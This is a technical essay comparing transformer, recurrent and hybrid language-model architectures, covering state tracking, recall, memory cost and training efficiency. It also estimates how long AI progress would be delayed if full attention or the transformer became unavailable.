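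A model with attention in only four of its 56 layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks. After further training on long texts, a version of it found the right number in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

Newer update rules have recovered part of the lost ability. The gated delta rule made a single hidden number much easier to find, but looking up an arbitrary entry in a list is still hard. In *Olmo Hybrid*, a small Gated DeltaNet model had to return one entry from a list of zeros and ones, where guessing gives 50%. It was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, while a transformer was nearly perfect. Lack of storage does not explain these errors, because a list of 128 zeros and ones contains only 128 bits.

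### Tracking a changing state

Three cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. The ball moves to position 2, then to position 3, and stays there. If the same swaps happen in the order 2–3, 1–2, 1–2, the ball ends up in position 1. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough to locate the ball.

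A recurrent network can solve this with three numbers that mark where the ball is. Each swap exchanges two of them:

(1, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 1)

Mamba's update cannot make this exchange, because it multiplies each entry of the state by a separate number and never moves anything from one entry to another. A transformer can process all the swaps at once, but the effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left the ball. Tracking the ball takes several rounds of combining swaps, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers for this.

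Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that S4 and Mamba share this limit with transformers. With a fixed number of layers, none of them can track rearrangements of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely believed but unproved conjecture which means, roughly, that some problems need a circuit whose depth grows with the input, even if only slowly. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), the hardness result applies to five or more objects, so the three cups illustrate the task but the proof does not cover them.

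Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also measured how many layers each design needed to reach 90% accuracy on sequences of rearrangements. An ordinary recurrent network needed one layer at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. Following a program that swaps the values of its variables involves the same kind of problem, as does following a chess game that lists only the start and end square of each move.

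The limit applies to answers that a model gives in a single pass. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap can refer back to its own text, but it has to generate more tokens.

The delta rule comes close to making a swap. It multiplies the state by I − βkkᵀ, and with k = (1, −1, 0)/√2 the result depends on β:

- β = 1 turns (1, 0, 0) into (½, ½, 0), which leaves half the ball under each cup.
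- β = 2 turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), which is the swap.

The usual version keeps β between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) extended the range to 2 and similarly allowed negative multipliers in Mamba. After training on strings of up to 40 zeros and ones, the modified Mamba could identify whether strings of up to 256 contained an odd number of ones, while the original did no better than chance. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters still trained stably after these changes and predicted ordinary text about as well as before. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several delta-rule updates per token, which allows more complicated rearrangements in one step.

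*Olmo Hybrid* tested models on programs that repeatedly exchanged five variables. A Gated DeltaNet model with the wider range was nearly perfect through 128 updates, while a transformer's accuracy fell quickly. With the usual range, Gated DeltaNet scored 22% at 128 updates, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, two large models with recurrent layers, have the usual range, so recurrent layers do not guarantee that a large model can track such updates.

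### Which words each design predicts better

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Olmo 3 is a transformer. Olmo Hybrid replaces three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, but its data and training are very similar. Li and Merrill gave the same text to the seven-billion-parameter version of each and compared their losses token by token.

| Tokens | How much lower the hybrid's loss was |
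|---|---|
| All | 0.032 |
| Nouns, verbs and similar words that do not repeat earlier text | 0.065 |
| Completing a repeated run of five tokens | 0.0025 |

In prose, the hybrid's advantage was 0.038 on words that carry most of the meaning and 0.024 on grammatical words such as "of" and "the". The advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in both prose and code. A closing bracket has to match an opening bracket earlier in the text, which attention can look up directly.

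Li and Merrill then built short tests in which the relevant information came 32 to 1,024 tokens earlier. The hybrid was generally better at choosing the pronoun for a person with a given role and at naming the person with a given attribute. At every distance, the transformer was better at supplying a closing bracket. Since all three tasks require distant information, distance alone does not determine which design does better.

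Li and Merrill speculate that recurrent layers help a model follow who and what a text is about. Word type, frequency, repetition and the other factors they measured explain only about 0.2% of the variation between individual tokens, but they found the same broad patterns in the transformer and mixed models from Waleffe and colleagues. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) concludes that a single overall loss is too coarse a measure for comparing these designs.

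### Which tests of redundancy recurrent models pass

Purely recurrent models match transformers' loss at equal compute, at least up to about seven billion parameters. They probably also improve with scale at a similar rate. The xLSTM study found nearly equal scaling exponents, and the *Olmo Hybrid* experiments, on models of up to about one billion parameters, found no statistically clear difference between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer. Both studies used models much smaller than the largest ones in use.

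Models with a fixed-size memory do not match transformers' abilities because they are unreliable at exact copying and lookup. Some track state better than transformers do, but that does not help a user who needs an exact quotation from a long contract.

They partly meet the availability test. Waleffe and colleagues released their training code and an eight-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so a developer would not have to start from scratch. But scaling such a model up a hundredfold would still be risky.

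## Models that mix recurrent and attention layers

Recurrent networks can follow a changing state but are unreliable at exact lookup. Transformers handle lookup well but have trouble following a changing state, so hybrid models use both recurrent and attention layers. Several developers now build large hybrids, with attention in about a quarter of the layers or fewer.

### Three recurrent layers to one attention layer

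The most common layout repeats a block of three recurrent layers followed by one full-attention layer throughout the network. Every layer adds its output to the same running vector at each position, so an attention layer can retrieve information computed by the recurrent layers below it, and the recurrent layers above can use what it retrieved.

Some tasks need both state tracking and recall. Suppose a program stores a long list of zeros and ones, sets a = 36 and b = 23, swaps its variables many times, and then asks for the list entry at position a. Following the swaps takes state tracking, and reading the entry takes recall. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve this task for lists and swap sequences of any length. A recurrent network alone cannot, because its memory is limited, and neither can a transformer alone, if the conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ holds. In their tests, a small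 hybrid had essentially perfect accuracy up to 128 swaps. This required letting the delta rule's writing strength go up to 2. With the usual limit of 1, its accuracy at 128 swaps was 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Recurrent layers can also keep track of word order. Most transformers use rotations to mark position, but Zhang and colleagues left them out of Kimi Linear's attention layers and relied on the recurrent layers instead. The model averaged 54.5 on long texts, compared with 51.8 for a version that kept the rotations.

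### How much memory the layout saves

Attention layers store the keys and values for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Replacing most of these layers with recurrent ones shrinks the cache but adds a fixed amount of memory for the recurrent states.

Kimi K3, a large hybrid from Moonshot AI, has 24 attention layers and 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), the attention layers together store 27,648 bytes per token at 16-bit precision, or 1,152 bytes per layer. If all 93 layers were attention layers of this kind, they would store 107,136 bytes per token.

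Each KDA layer has 96 heads. If every head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, as in Kimi Linear, one layer holds 1,572,864 numbers, which take about 3.1 MB at 16 bits each. The 69 layers then need 217 MB, however long the text is.

| Length of text (tokens) | Attention in all 93 layers | K3's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 GB | 0.24 GB |
| 10,000 | 1.07 GB | 0.49 GB |
| 100,000 | 10.7 GB | 3.0 GB |
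| 1,000,000 | 107 GB | 27.9 GB |

The mixed model needs more memory than an attention-only model for texts shorter than about 2,700 tokens, and less for longer ones. At a million tokens it uses 74% less. It can't save much more than that, because its remaining attention layers still store data for every token.

K3's attention layers already use a compressed form called multi-head latent attention, which stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. Ordinary attention with 96 heads of length 128 would store 24,576, by the formula in *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026). Compression reduces the cache about 43-fold, and replacing three-quarters of the layers reduces it roughly another fourfold. Most of the saving over the attention of 2017 comes from improving attention itself.

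A smaller cache also makes generation faster. At a length of one million tokens, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.84 milliseconds per token for Kimi Linear and 11.48 for a full-attention model of the same size, a 6.3-fold difference. Part of this difference comes from using the spare memory to handle more requests at once, and with a single request it was 2.2-fold. The two models took about the same time to process prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

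### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Most hybrids differ from other released models in data and training as well as architecture, so their scores are weak evidence of the mixer's effect. The seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 are much more alike. Both were trained on about six trillion tokens at about the same speed.

The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. The percentage savings in compute were about the same. After further training on selected data, the hybrid led in mathematics, code, general question answering and both groups of multiple-choice tests. On RULER, which tests finding and combining details in long inputs, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, with the same method of adapting to long texts. At 4,000 tokens, the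 hybrid was three points behind.

Ai2 replaced the three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers that use sliding-window attention, which looks back over only the latest 4,096 tokens. The result therefore shows that Gated DeltaNet can be better than windowed attention when some full attention remains, but it does not directly compare recurrence with full attention. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also says that the hybrid used an improved data mix from the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, so some of the gain may come from the data.

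Merrill and colleagues controlled the data more tightly in a study of smaller models. They trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured its loss after five different amounts of text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the two designs when all five constants could vary. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% ranges did not overlap.

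If B were the only difference, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens. This multiple is very sensitive to B, and using opposite ends of the two ranges gives anything from 1.1 to 3.0. Merrill and colleagues project that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3-fold at one billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. Their curves predicted the loss of the seven-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3%, but the difference they project between the designs at 10²² FLOP is 0.042, and its range includes zero. The evidence for a saving is therefore good at the sizes they trained but much weaker at larger ones.

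The study also compared types of recurrent layer. The table shows loss (lower is better) in bits per byte of text, averaged over tests of mathematics, code and question answering.

| Design | 760 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet with attention, 3:1 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet alone | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 with attention, 3:1 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
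| Mamba-2 alone | 0.750 | 0.718 |

In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, ranks the designs in this order and writes that the gaps persisted as the models grew. The paper supports the exact order only at one billion parameters. At all six smaller sizes, the Mamba-2 hybrid did better than the transformer. Gated DeltaNet's lead over Mamba-2 is more consistent, which suggests that the choice of recurrent layer matters as much as the decision to mix it with attention.

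It is less clear why the hybrid learns faster. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a design able to represent more kinds of computation can learn more of the small skills that text prediction requires. But limiting the delta rule's writing strength to 1, which removes some of that ability, hardly changed the loss. For the one-billion-parameter hybrid, the loss was 0.667 with the limit and 0.669 without it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this result may conflict with their theory.

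### Kimi Linear against its full-attention twin

Moonshot AI ran a comparison with larger models in *Kimi Linear*. Zhang and colleagues trained a KDA hybrid, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and a model with full attention in every layer, all with the same training recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which about three billion were active for any one token, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. These are some of their scores:

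| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid did better than full attention on most tests, but it tied on MATH and was slightly behind on three of the eight long-text tests. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says the hybrid won by a sizeable margin on every task. Still, nothing in the table suggests that removing three-quarters of the attention layers did any harm. Mixing layer types does not guarantee an improvement on long texts, since the Gated DeltaNet hybrid did worse than full attention on them.

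The gain in training efficiency was smaller than in the Olmo study. From five pairs of smaller models, Zhang and colleagues estimated that full attention needs about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss. This may understate the hybrid's advantage, because they tuned the settings for full attention and reused them for KDA. But their fitted exponents were 0.0527 for the hybrid and 0.0536 for full attention, which implies that the hybrid's lead shrinks as compute grows. If extrapolated, the curves would meet at around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the compute of the largest training runs. The models covered only about a ninefold range of compute, which is too narrow to confirm or rule out this trend.

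Both studies varied the proportion of attention. The Olmo figures are bits per byte at one billion parameters, and the Kimi figures are perplexity on unseen text. Only figures within the same column are comparable.

| Recurrent to attention layers | Olmo | Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.682 | 5.77 |
| 1:1 | 0.674 | 5.66 |
| 3:1 | 0.669 | 5.65 |
| 7:1 | 0.675 | 5.70 |
| 15:1 | – | 5.82 |
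| Recurrent only | 0.677 | – |

Models with 1:1, 3:1 and 7:1 ratios of recurrent to attention layers differ little in performance, and 3:1 is popular partly because it takes fewer resources to run than 1:1. The Kimi model did worse with only one attention layer in sixteen than with attention in every layer.

### Adoption in large models

By early 2026 several developers had released hybrids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4 use Mamba layers. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters, uses attention in about 15% of its mixing layers and Mamba-2 in the rest.

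Moonshot released K3 in July 2026. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, and an input limit of about one million tokens. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but outperformed the other models. A design with attention in only about a quarter of its layers can therefore perform nearly as well as the best models.

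It is hard to say how much of K3's performance comes from KDA. Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K3* claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2. That figure covers several changes:

- KDA
- attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers
- a sparser mixture of experts, with 16 of 896 experts active for each token
- better training and data recipes

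The announcement does not give each change's share of the gain. If the factor of 1.16 from *Kimi Linear* held at K3's size, KDA would account for a small part of the gain and the other changes for a factor of about 2.2.

Other developers have since adopted KDA. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from the Russian company Yandex that uses three KDA layers for each layer of full attention. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered its loss by about 0.02. According to the report, loss was a poor guide to how models ranked on practical tests, so the benefit to users may be larger or smaller than this figure suggests. The recent model GLM-5.3-Flash also uses KDA.

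Some of the newest hybrids also reduce the computation in their remaining attention layers. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 full-attention layers with sparse attention. Raschka explains that a small learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the model attends only to those. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the same kind of component, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). Not all models have switched to recurrence. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B combines attention over short stretches of text with attention over the whole input.

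Adoption of hybrids among open models is well documented, but the developers of the leading closed models do not disclose whether theirs use recurrent layers. In March 2026 Lambert put the chance that at least one of the three leading companies used them at about 50%, which he called "a total guess". He noted that those companies might have found other designs that are just as efficient.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

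The Chinese developer MiniMax adopted a hybrid early and then abandoned it. Its model Text-01 used linear attention in seven of every eight mixing layers, and its reasoning model M1 used linear attention too. The next model, M2, had full attention throughout. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in a blog post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

His main concern was evaluation. When MiniMax built Text-01, the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the tests developers used at the time. At a larger scale, it showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require combining several facts or steps. MiniMax devised a test for this weakness that took less compute, and improved the hybrid until the difference seemed to disappear. But the team did not know whether that result would hold for still larger models, or whether other weaknesses remained.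 Measuring a difference reliably also takes more compute on harder tasks.

Sun also gave practical reasons:

- **Numerical precision.** Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.
- **Prefix caching.** Many requests begin with text that the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. A service saves money by reusing the stored results, and a new architecture has to support this.
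- **Speculative decoding.** To speed up generation, a service can draft several tokens cheaply and have the large model check them together. How to do this well with linear attention was still an open question.
- **Immature software.** Many linear designs spend much of their time moving data even during training, so they waste computing power unless engineers optimise them heavily.

In theory, linear attention starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens. Sun argued that these practical problems kept MiniMax from getting that benefit in a real service, but he thought they could all be solved.

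MiniMax also tried to convert a full-attention model into one that used sliding windows in some layers. The converted model got noticeably worse as texts got longer. Sun's team found that many of the model's long-distance lookup patterns had formed early in pretraining, and that later training could hardly change them. This suggests that developers should choose the mix of layer types before pretraining starts.

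Ai2's results with Olmo Hybrid support some of these concerns. Ai2 gave the model much the same post-training as Olmo 3. The hybrid's reasoning version scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (66.2 against 69.6). This resembles MiniMax's experience, although Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training examples suited the older model better. The hybrid's scores also fell sharply unless they turned off a software optimisation or stored the recurrent state at 32 bits, probably because rounding errors build up from one state update to the next. Without the optimisation, the hybrid generated text at roughly half to nine-tenths of Olmo 3's speed.

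But weak reasoning does not seem inevitable. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Kimi Linear and a matching full-attention model on mathematics, the hybrid improved faster on the training problems and on two separate tests. Text-01 had a smaller share of attention than Kimi Linear, and its linear attention lacked the delta rule. Either difference could explain the contrasting results, but nobody has tested this at MiniMax's scale.

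The practical objections have weakened since then. Prefix caching is awkward for recurrent layers because a state can't be cut back to an earlier point in the text, so the service has to save copies of it along the way. By the calculation above, one copy of K3's state takes as much room as its attention cache for about 7,900 tokens. But Moonshot wrote a caching method for KDA and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The company says that more than 90% of input tokens in coding work now come from the cache. SGLang, a similar program, supported *Kimi K3* from the day the model came out.

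The problem of evaluation is harder to dismiss because the controlled comparisons stop at 48 billion parameters, and Moonshot has not published a full-attention version of K3. K3 does well on public tests, but it could still have a hidden weakness in reasoning. MiniMax also looked for ways to handle long texts with less computation, but it later moved to sparse attention in M3 rather than returning to linear attention.

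### What hybrids replace

Hybrids are good evidence that attention is redundant in most layers of a language model, as long as some layers keep it. In the Olmo and Kimi studies, replacing about three-quarters of the attention layers did not raise the loss, and K3 shows that developers can train such a model with trillions of parameters.

The evidence for removing the remaining quarter of the attention layers is much weaker. Gated DeltaNet without attention had a slightly lower loss than the transformer at one billion parameters, but a model can have a low loss and still recall poorly. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model, had about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo Hybrid. On RULER, Falcon Mamba scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and 4.7 at 32,000, while Olmo Hybrid scored 92.7 and 86.4. Falcon Mamba uses an older recurrent layer and different training data, so a newer recurrent model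 would probably do better. But developers of large hybrids have kept some attention, and K3.1 Pro's sparse attention can still select any earlier token.

Recurrent layers, long a rival to the transformer, are now used in models that still depend on attention. A proven hybrid would be an option for a developer barred from using full attention in every layer, but not for one barred from using attention at all. Hybrids have still made a complete ban somewhat easier to adapt to, because developers now have fast code for recurrent layers and experience training them at very large sizes.

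## How long progress would stall if one architecture were unavailable

Losing an architecture could delay a developer, who would have to find a substitute, switch to it and, if it were less efficient, use more compute to reach the same results. The length of the delay would depend on when the architecture was lost. A developer who lost the transformer in 2017 would have had to fall back on the LSTM, but one who lost it today could choose among several tested designs.

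If models with full attention in every layer became unavailable today, finding a replacement would take almost no time, because large hybrids already exist. Switching would take longer. The largest training runs usually last three or four months, according to outside estimates cited by LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, and preparation adds to that. MiniMax's problems with precision and caching show that software can delay even an experienced team. But Moonshot published Kimi Linear in 2025 and released a model nearly 60 times as large in July 2026, so a team with working code can probably switch in about a year.

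### Making up lost efficiency with compute

Suppose that the largest training run uses C₀ FLOP on the day the architecture becomes unavailable, and that the substitute needs r times as much compute to reach the same loss. Developers need r · C₀ to get back to where they were. If the compute in the largest runs grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches C₀ · gᵗ after t years, and developers catch up when

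C₀ · gᵗ = r · C₀

C₀ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

delay = ln(r) / ln(g)

The table compares growth of 4.1 times a year, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate for leading language models, with much slower growth.

| Efficiency gap (r) | Delay if compute grows 4.1 times a year | Delay if compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 29 (LSTM, harder loss target) | 2.4 years | 4.9 years |
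| 77 (LSTM, extrapolated to 2017) | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |

The delay depends on the logarithm of r, so errors in r change it relatively little. Forethought gives the 2017 gap as 91 instead of 77, which adds only about six weeks. Errors in g matter more, and if compute stopped growing, developers could never make up the difference this way.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- The substitute is ready on the first day.
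- The efficiency gap is the same at every scale.
- Compute keeps growing at the old rate, even if the new models disappoint investors.
- Developers have enough data for the larger runs. Under Chinchilla scaling, 29 times the compute calls for about 5.4 times as much text.
- Models with equal loss are equally useful.

Companies can build data centres while researchers look for a substitute, so the two delays overlap. Suppose that finding a substitute and switching to it takes three years, and that the substitute needs 29 times as much compute to match the original architecture. Compute would take about 2.4 years to grow that much. After three years, the largest runs would use about 69 times as much compute as before, more than enough to cover the gap, so the total delay would be about three years. It would be 5.4 years only if companies stopped buying chips until they had a substitute.

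Better data can also shorten the delay. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They attribute a 12-fold efficiency gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to model recipes, which include architecture, settings and the rules for adjusting parameters. Over six years, the gain from data averages about 1.5-fold a year. If the substitute architecture benefited equally, the delay for a 77-fold gap would fall from 3.1 years to 2.4.

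That estimate comes from small models and ten fairly easy tests, so it may not apply to the largest training runs. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helped at small scale but hurt with enough compute.

### When the efficiency gap grows

If the gap is constant, the formula gives both the time developers need to regain the old level and how far they remain behind where they would have been. If the gap grows with compute, they fall further behind every year.

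Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, show how fast this could happen. When the transformer's compute grows by a factor of k, the LSTM's must grow by k^(0.093/0.067), or about k^1.39, to match it. If compute for both grows 4.1-fold a year, each year of transformer progress would take an LSTM about 1.39 years. The table starts from a gap of 29.

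| Further transformer progress to match | Time needed with a constant gap | Time needed with a growing gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 year | 3.4 years | 3.8 years |
| 5 years | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |
| 10 years | 12.4 years | 16.3 years |

After ten years' worth of transformer progress, the lag has grown from 2.4 years to 6.3. The lag also depends on the starting value of r, which developers would need to know at the scale of their largest runs. A value from small models would greatly underestimate the lag.

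These figures describe a return to the original LSTM, which developers would be unlikely to choose now. For xLSTM and the best hybrids, r is close to or below 1 in published comparisons of loss, so the formula gives little or no delay. The formula doesn't account for purely recurrent models' difficulty with exact recall, which extra compute might not fix.

### The dispute over a world without transformers

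In 2021, participants in an online discussion about the pace of AI progress disagreed about what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer. One side did not consider the move from the LSTM to the transformer an abrupt jump, because the measured gain was not that large. A change from a method that did not scale to one that did would have surprised them.

The other side answered that the transformer was such a change. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues' curves suggested that this was because larger LSTMs gained little. On this view, a company that spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, would have seen poor results and given up. Work on large language models would have stopped there, and the field would have progressed slowly. As evidence, this side noted that no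 better recurrent network had appeared in the meantime to keep the trend going.

This side also tried to quantify the transformer's advantage. Extrapolating the results of Droppo and Elibol's speech models to GPT-3's compute gave a 6.4-fold advantage, which corresponds to a delay of only 1.3 years under the delay formula. But the participant who made the calculation considered it a lower bound, because the speech models were already close to the irreducible loss and had little room to differ. Another participant recalculated the transformer's gain from the translation results in Vaswani and colleagues' paper. The results ranged from no gain to more than 300-fold depending on the method, and differed greatly between French and German.

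The first side replied that nobody can infer what would have happened from what did happen alone, because it depends on what other researchers would have tried. Many translation systems already combined attention with LSTMs by 2017, so the answer also depends on whether one imagines that nobody developed attention, or that attention was common but nobody thought of building a network mainly out of it. The participant who made this reply was less interested in an implausible hypothetical than in what had actually happened.

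Another participant accused the person who now called the transformer indispensable of inconsistency. That person had apparently once expected most differences between models to vanish with enough scale, and had thought that recurrent and convolutional networks might need only minor changes to keep up. The two positions are compatible if differences vanish only among designs that let signals and training corrections pass through many layers without fading or growing out of control. An LSTM could then stall unless it was modified to meet that condition.

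Later results support the earlier belief about repaired designs. Falcon Mamba, a recurrent network without attention, must have taken roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, assuming six FLOP per parameter per training token. That is not far below GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³, so recurrent networks can use compute on that scale.

But these networks appeared after the transformer and borrowed from it. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3 use a layout taken from Llama, and linear attention began as attention with the softmax removed. Researchers designed them largely to avoid the computation that the transformer's attention requires on long texts. Their existence does not show that anyone would have built them if the transformer had never existed.

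Some important parts of a better recurrent network were developed independently of the transformer. The delta rule dates from 1960, S4 drew on control theory, and Martin and Cundy published their parallel scan in 2017, before they could have learned much from the transformer. These parts were available, but for several years nobody combined them into a large language model. Without the transformer's success, researchers working on recurrent networks would have faced less competition from a better design, but they would also have had less reason to think that very large models were worth the money.

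If only "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) had never been written, the delay would probably have been short, because attention was already popular and other groups were experimenting with it. If attention itself had been unavailable, the delay is much harder to estimate, though several years seems possible.

### Why a missing method becomes easier to notice

Forethought argues that a method whose advantage grows with compute can't go unnoticed for long while training runs keep getting larger. The first version of a new design is usually poor, so at small scale a good idea can lose to an older design that researchers have spent years tuning.

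Suppose that a researcher builds a first, clumsy transformer that needs ten times as much compute as a good one. Dividing Forethought's figures for the transformer's gain over the LSTM by ten gives:

| Compute | Gain of a good transformer | Gain of the clumsy version |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 | 0.6 |
| About 10¹⁷ FLOP | 28 | 2.8 |
| Level of 2017 (extrapolated) | 91 | 9.1 |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, a badly built transformer does worse than an LSTM, and a researcher would probably drop it. At 2017 levels of compute, its advantage would be obvious. By 2026, in Forethought's illustration, a very badly built transformer might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better.

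If the argument is right, discoveries also slow down when compute stops growing. Using Gundlach and colleagues' projections, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold for training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

The effect of scale on measured savings could be much smaller over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company triples its compute between 2025 and 2026. The 2026 methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3 at the new scale and 2.5 at the old one. Davidson thinks companies measure progress every few months, when their compute has grown little, so this effect should distort their figures only slightly.

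Discoverability is a good reason to expect a short search once researchers are testing the right kind of design. It is weaker evidence that someone will think of the design or fund a test at a scale where its advantage is visible. A test at 10²³ FLOP uses a million times as much compute as one at 10¹⁷, so researchers can try far fewer ideas at that scale. Forethought's main example, the transformer, also comes from a record that includes only the methods people have found.

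### Designs that suit the chips

Computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Such cases are a serious problem for the discoverability argument, because researchers pay for chip time, and FLOP account for only part of that cost.

Suppose a new design needs one-tenth as many FLOP as the transformer but uses only 5% of the chip's computing capacity, while the transformer uses 50%. Both take the same time to train, so a researcher would see no reason to switch. If the new design's advantage grew with scale, a large enough experiment would still reveal it, but the slow early results might discourage anyone from funding that experiment.

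DeltaNet had a delay of this kind from 2021 to 2024, when it lacked an algorithm for training it quickly on graphics chips. Larger training runs would not have produced one. Three years is long compared with the delays in the formula.

Engineers have already adapted the best-known substitutes for attention to today's chips, so the hardware lottery is a weak objection to the claim that developers could replace most attention layers now. It is a stronger reason to doubt that they would quickly find something new if all the known designs were unavailable, because chips and software now favour the operations those designs use.

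### Architecture search run by AI

AI systems can now carry out part of the search for new sequence mixers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system that proposed designs, tested them and used the results to choose what to try next. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention and found 105 designs that the researchers call state of the art. The best improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba-2 did.

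A later experiment needed far fewer attempts. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up a team of 16 AI researchers, all running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each had a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes on its own work, while the team shared its results. The team had a budget of 80 rounds. In each round:

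1. A selection rule picked one AI researcher, favouring those with recent successes but leaving some chances for those with less of a record.
2. That researcher proposed a change, and two AI reviewers checked the mathematics, the likely speed and the novelty.
3. If the proposal passed, another agent wrote the code, and the program trained a model with about 150 million parameters.
4. The researcher studied the result and recorded lessons for the team.

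The program scored each model relative to Gated DeltaNet-2 on text prediction, common sense and retrieval. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a recurrent vector to the matrix memory. The vector contributes the same information for every query, while the matrix's contribution depends on the query. At 1.3 billion parameters, Context-First DeltaNet beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every test category.

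The search used little compute. The reference model at the smaller size trained on 15 billion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. All 80 rounds together would need at most about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, not counting the compute used to run GPT-6 Astra. That is less than 1/400,000 of the compute used in the largest known training run. A company that had to improve a substitute quickly would have enough compute for thousands of such searches.

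Without different backgrounds, the AI researchers' search stopped improving early, and without private notes, they made less progress from the same shared evidence. When only text prediction counted towards the score, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests.

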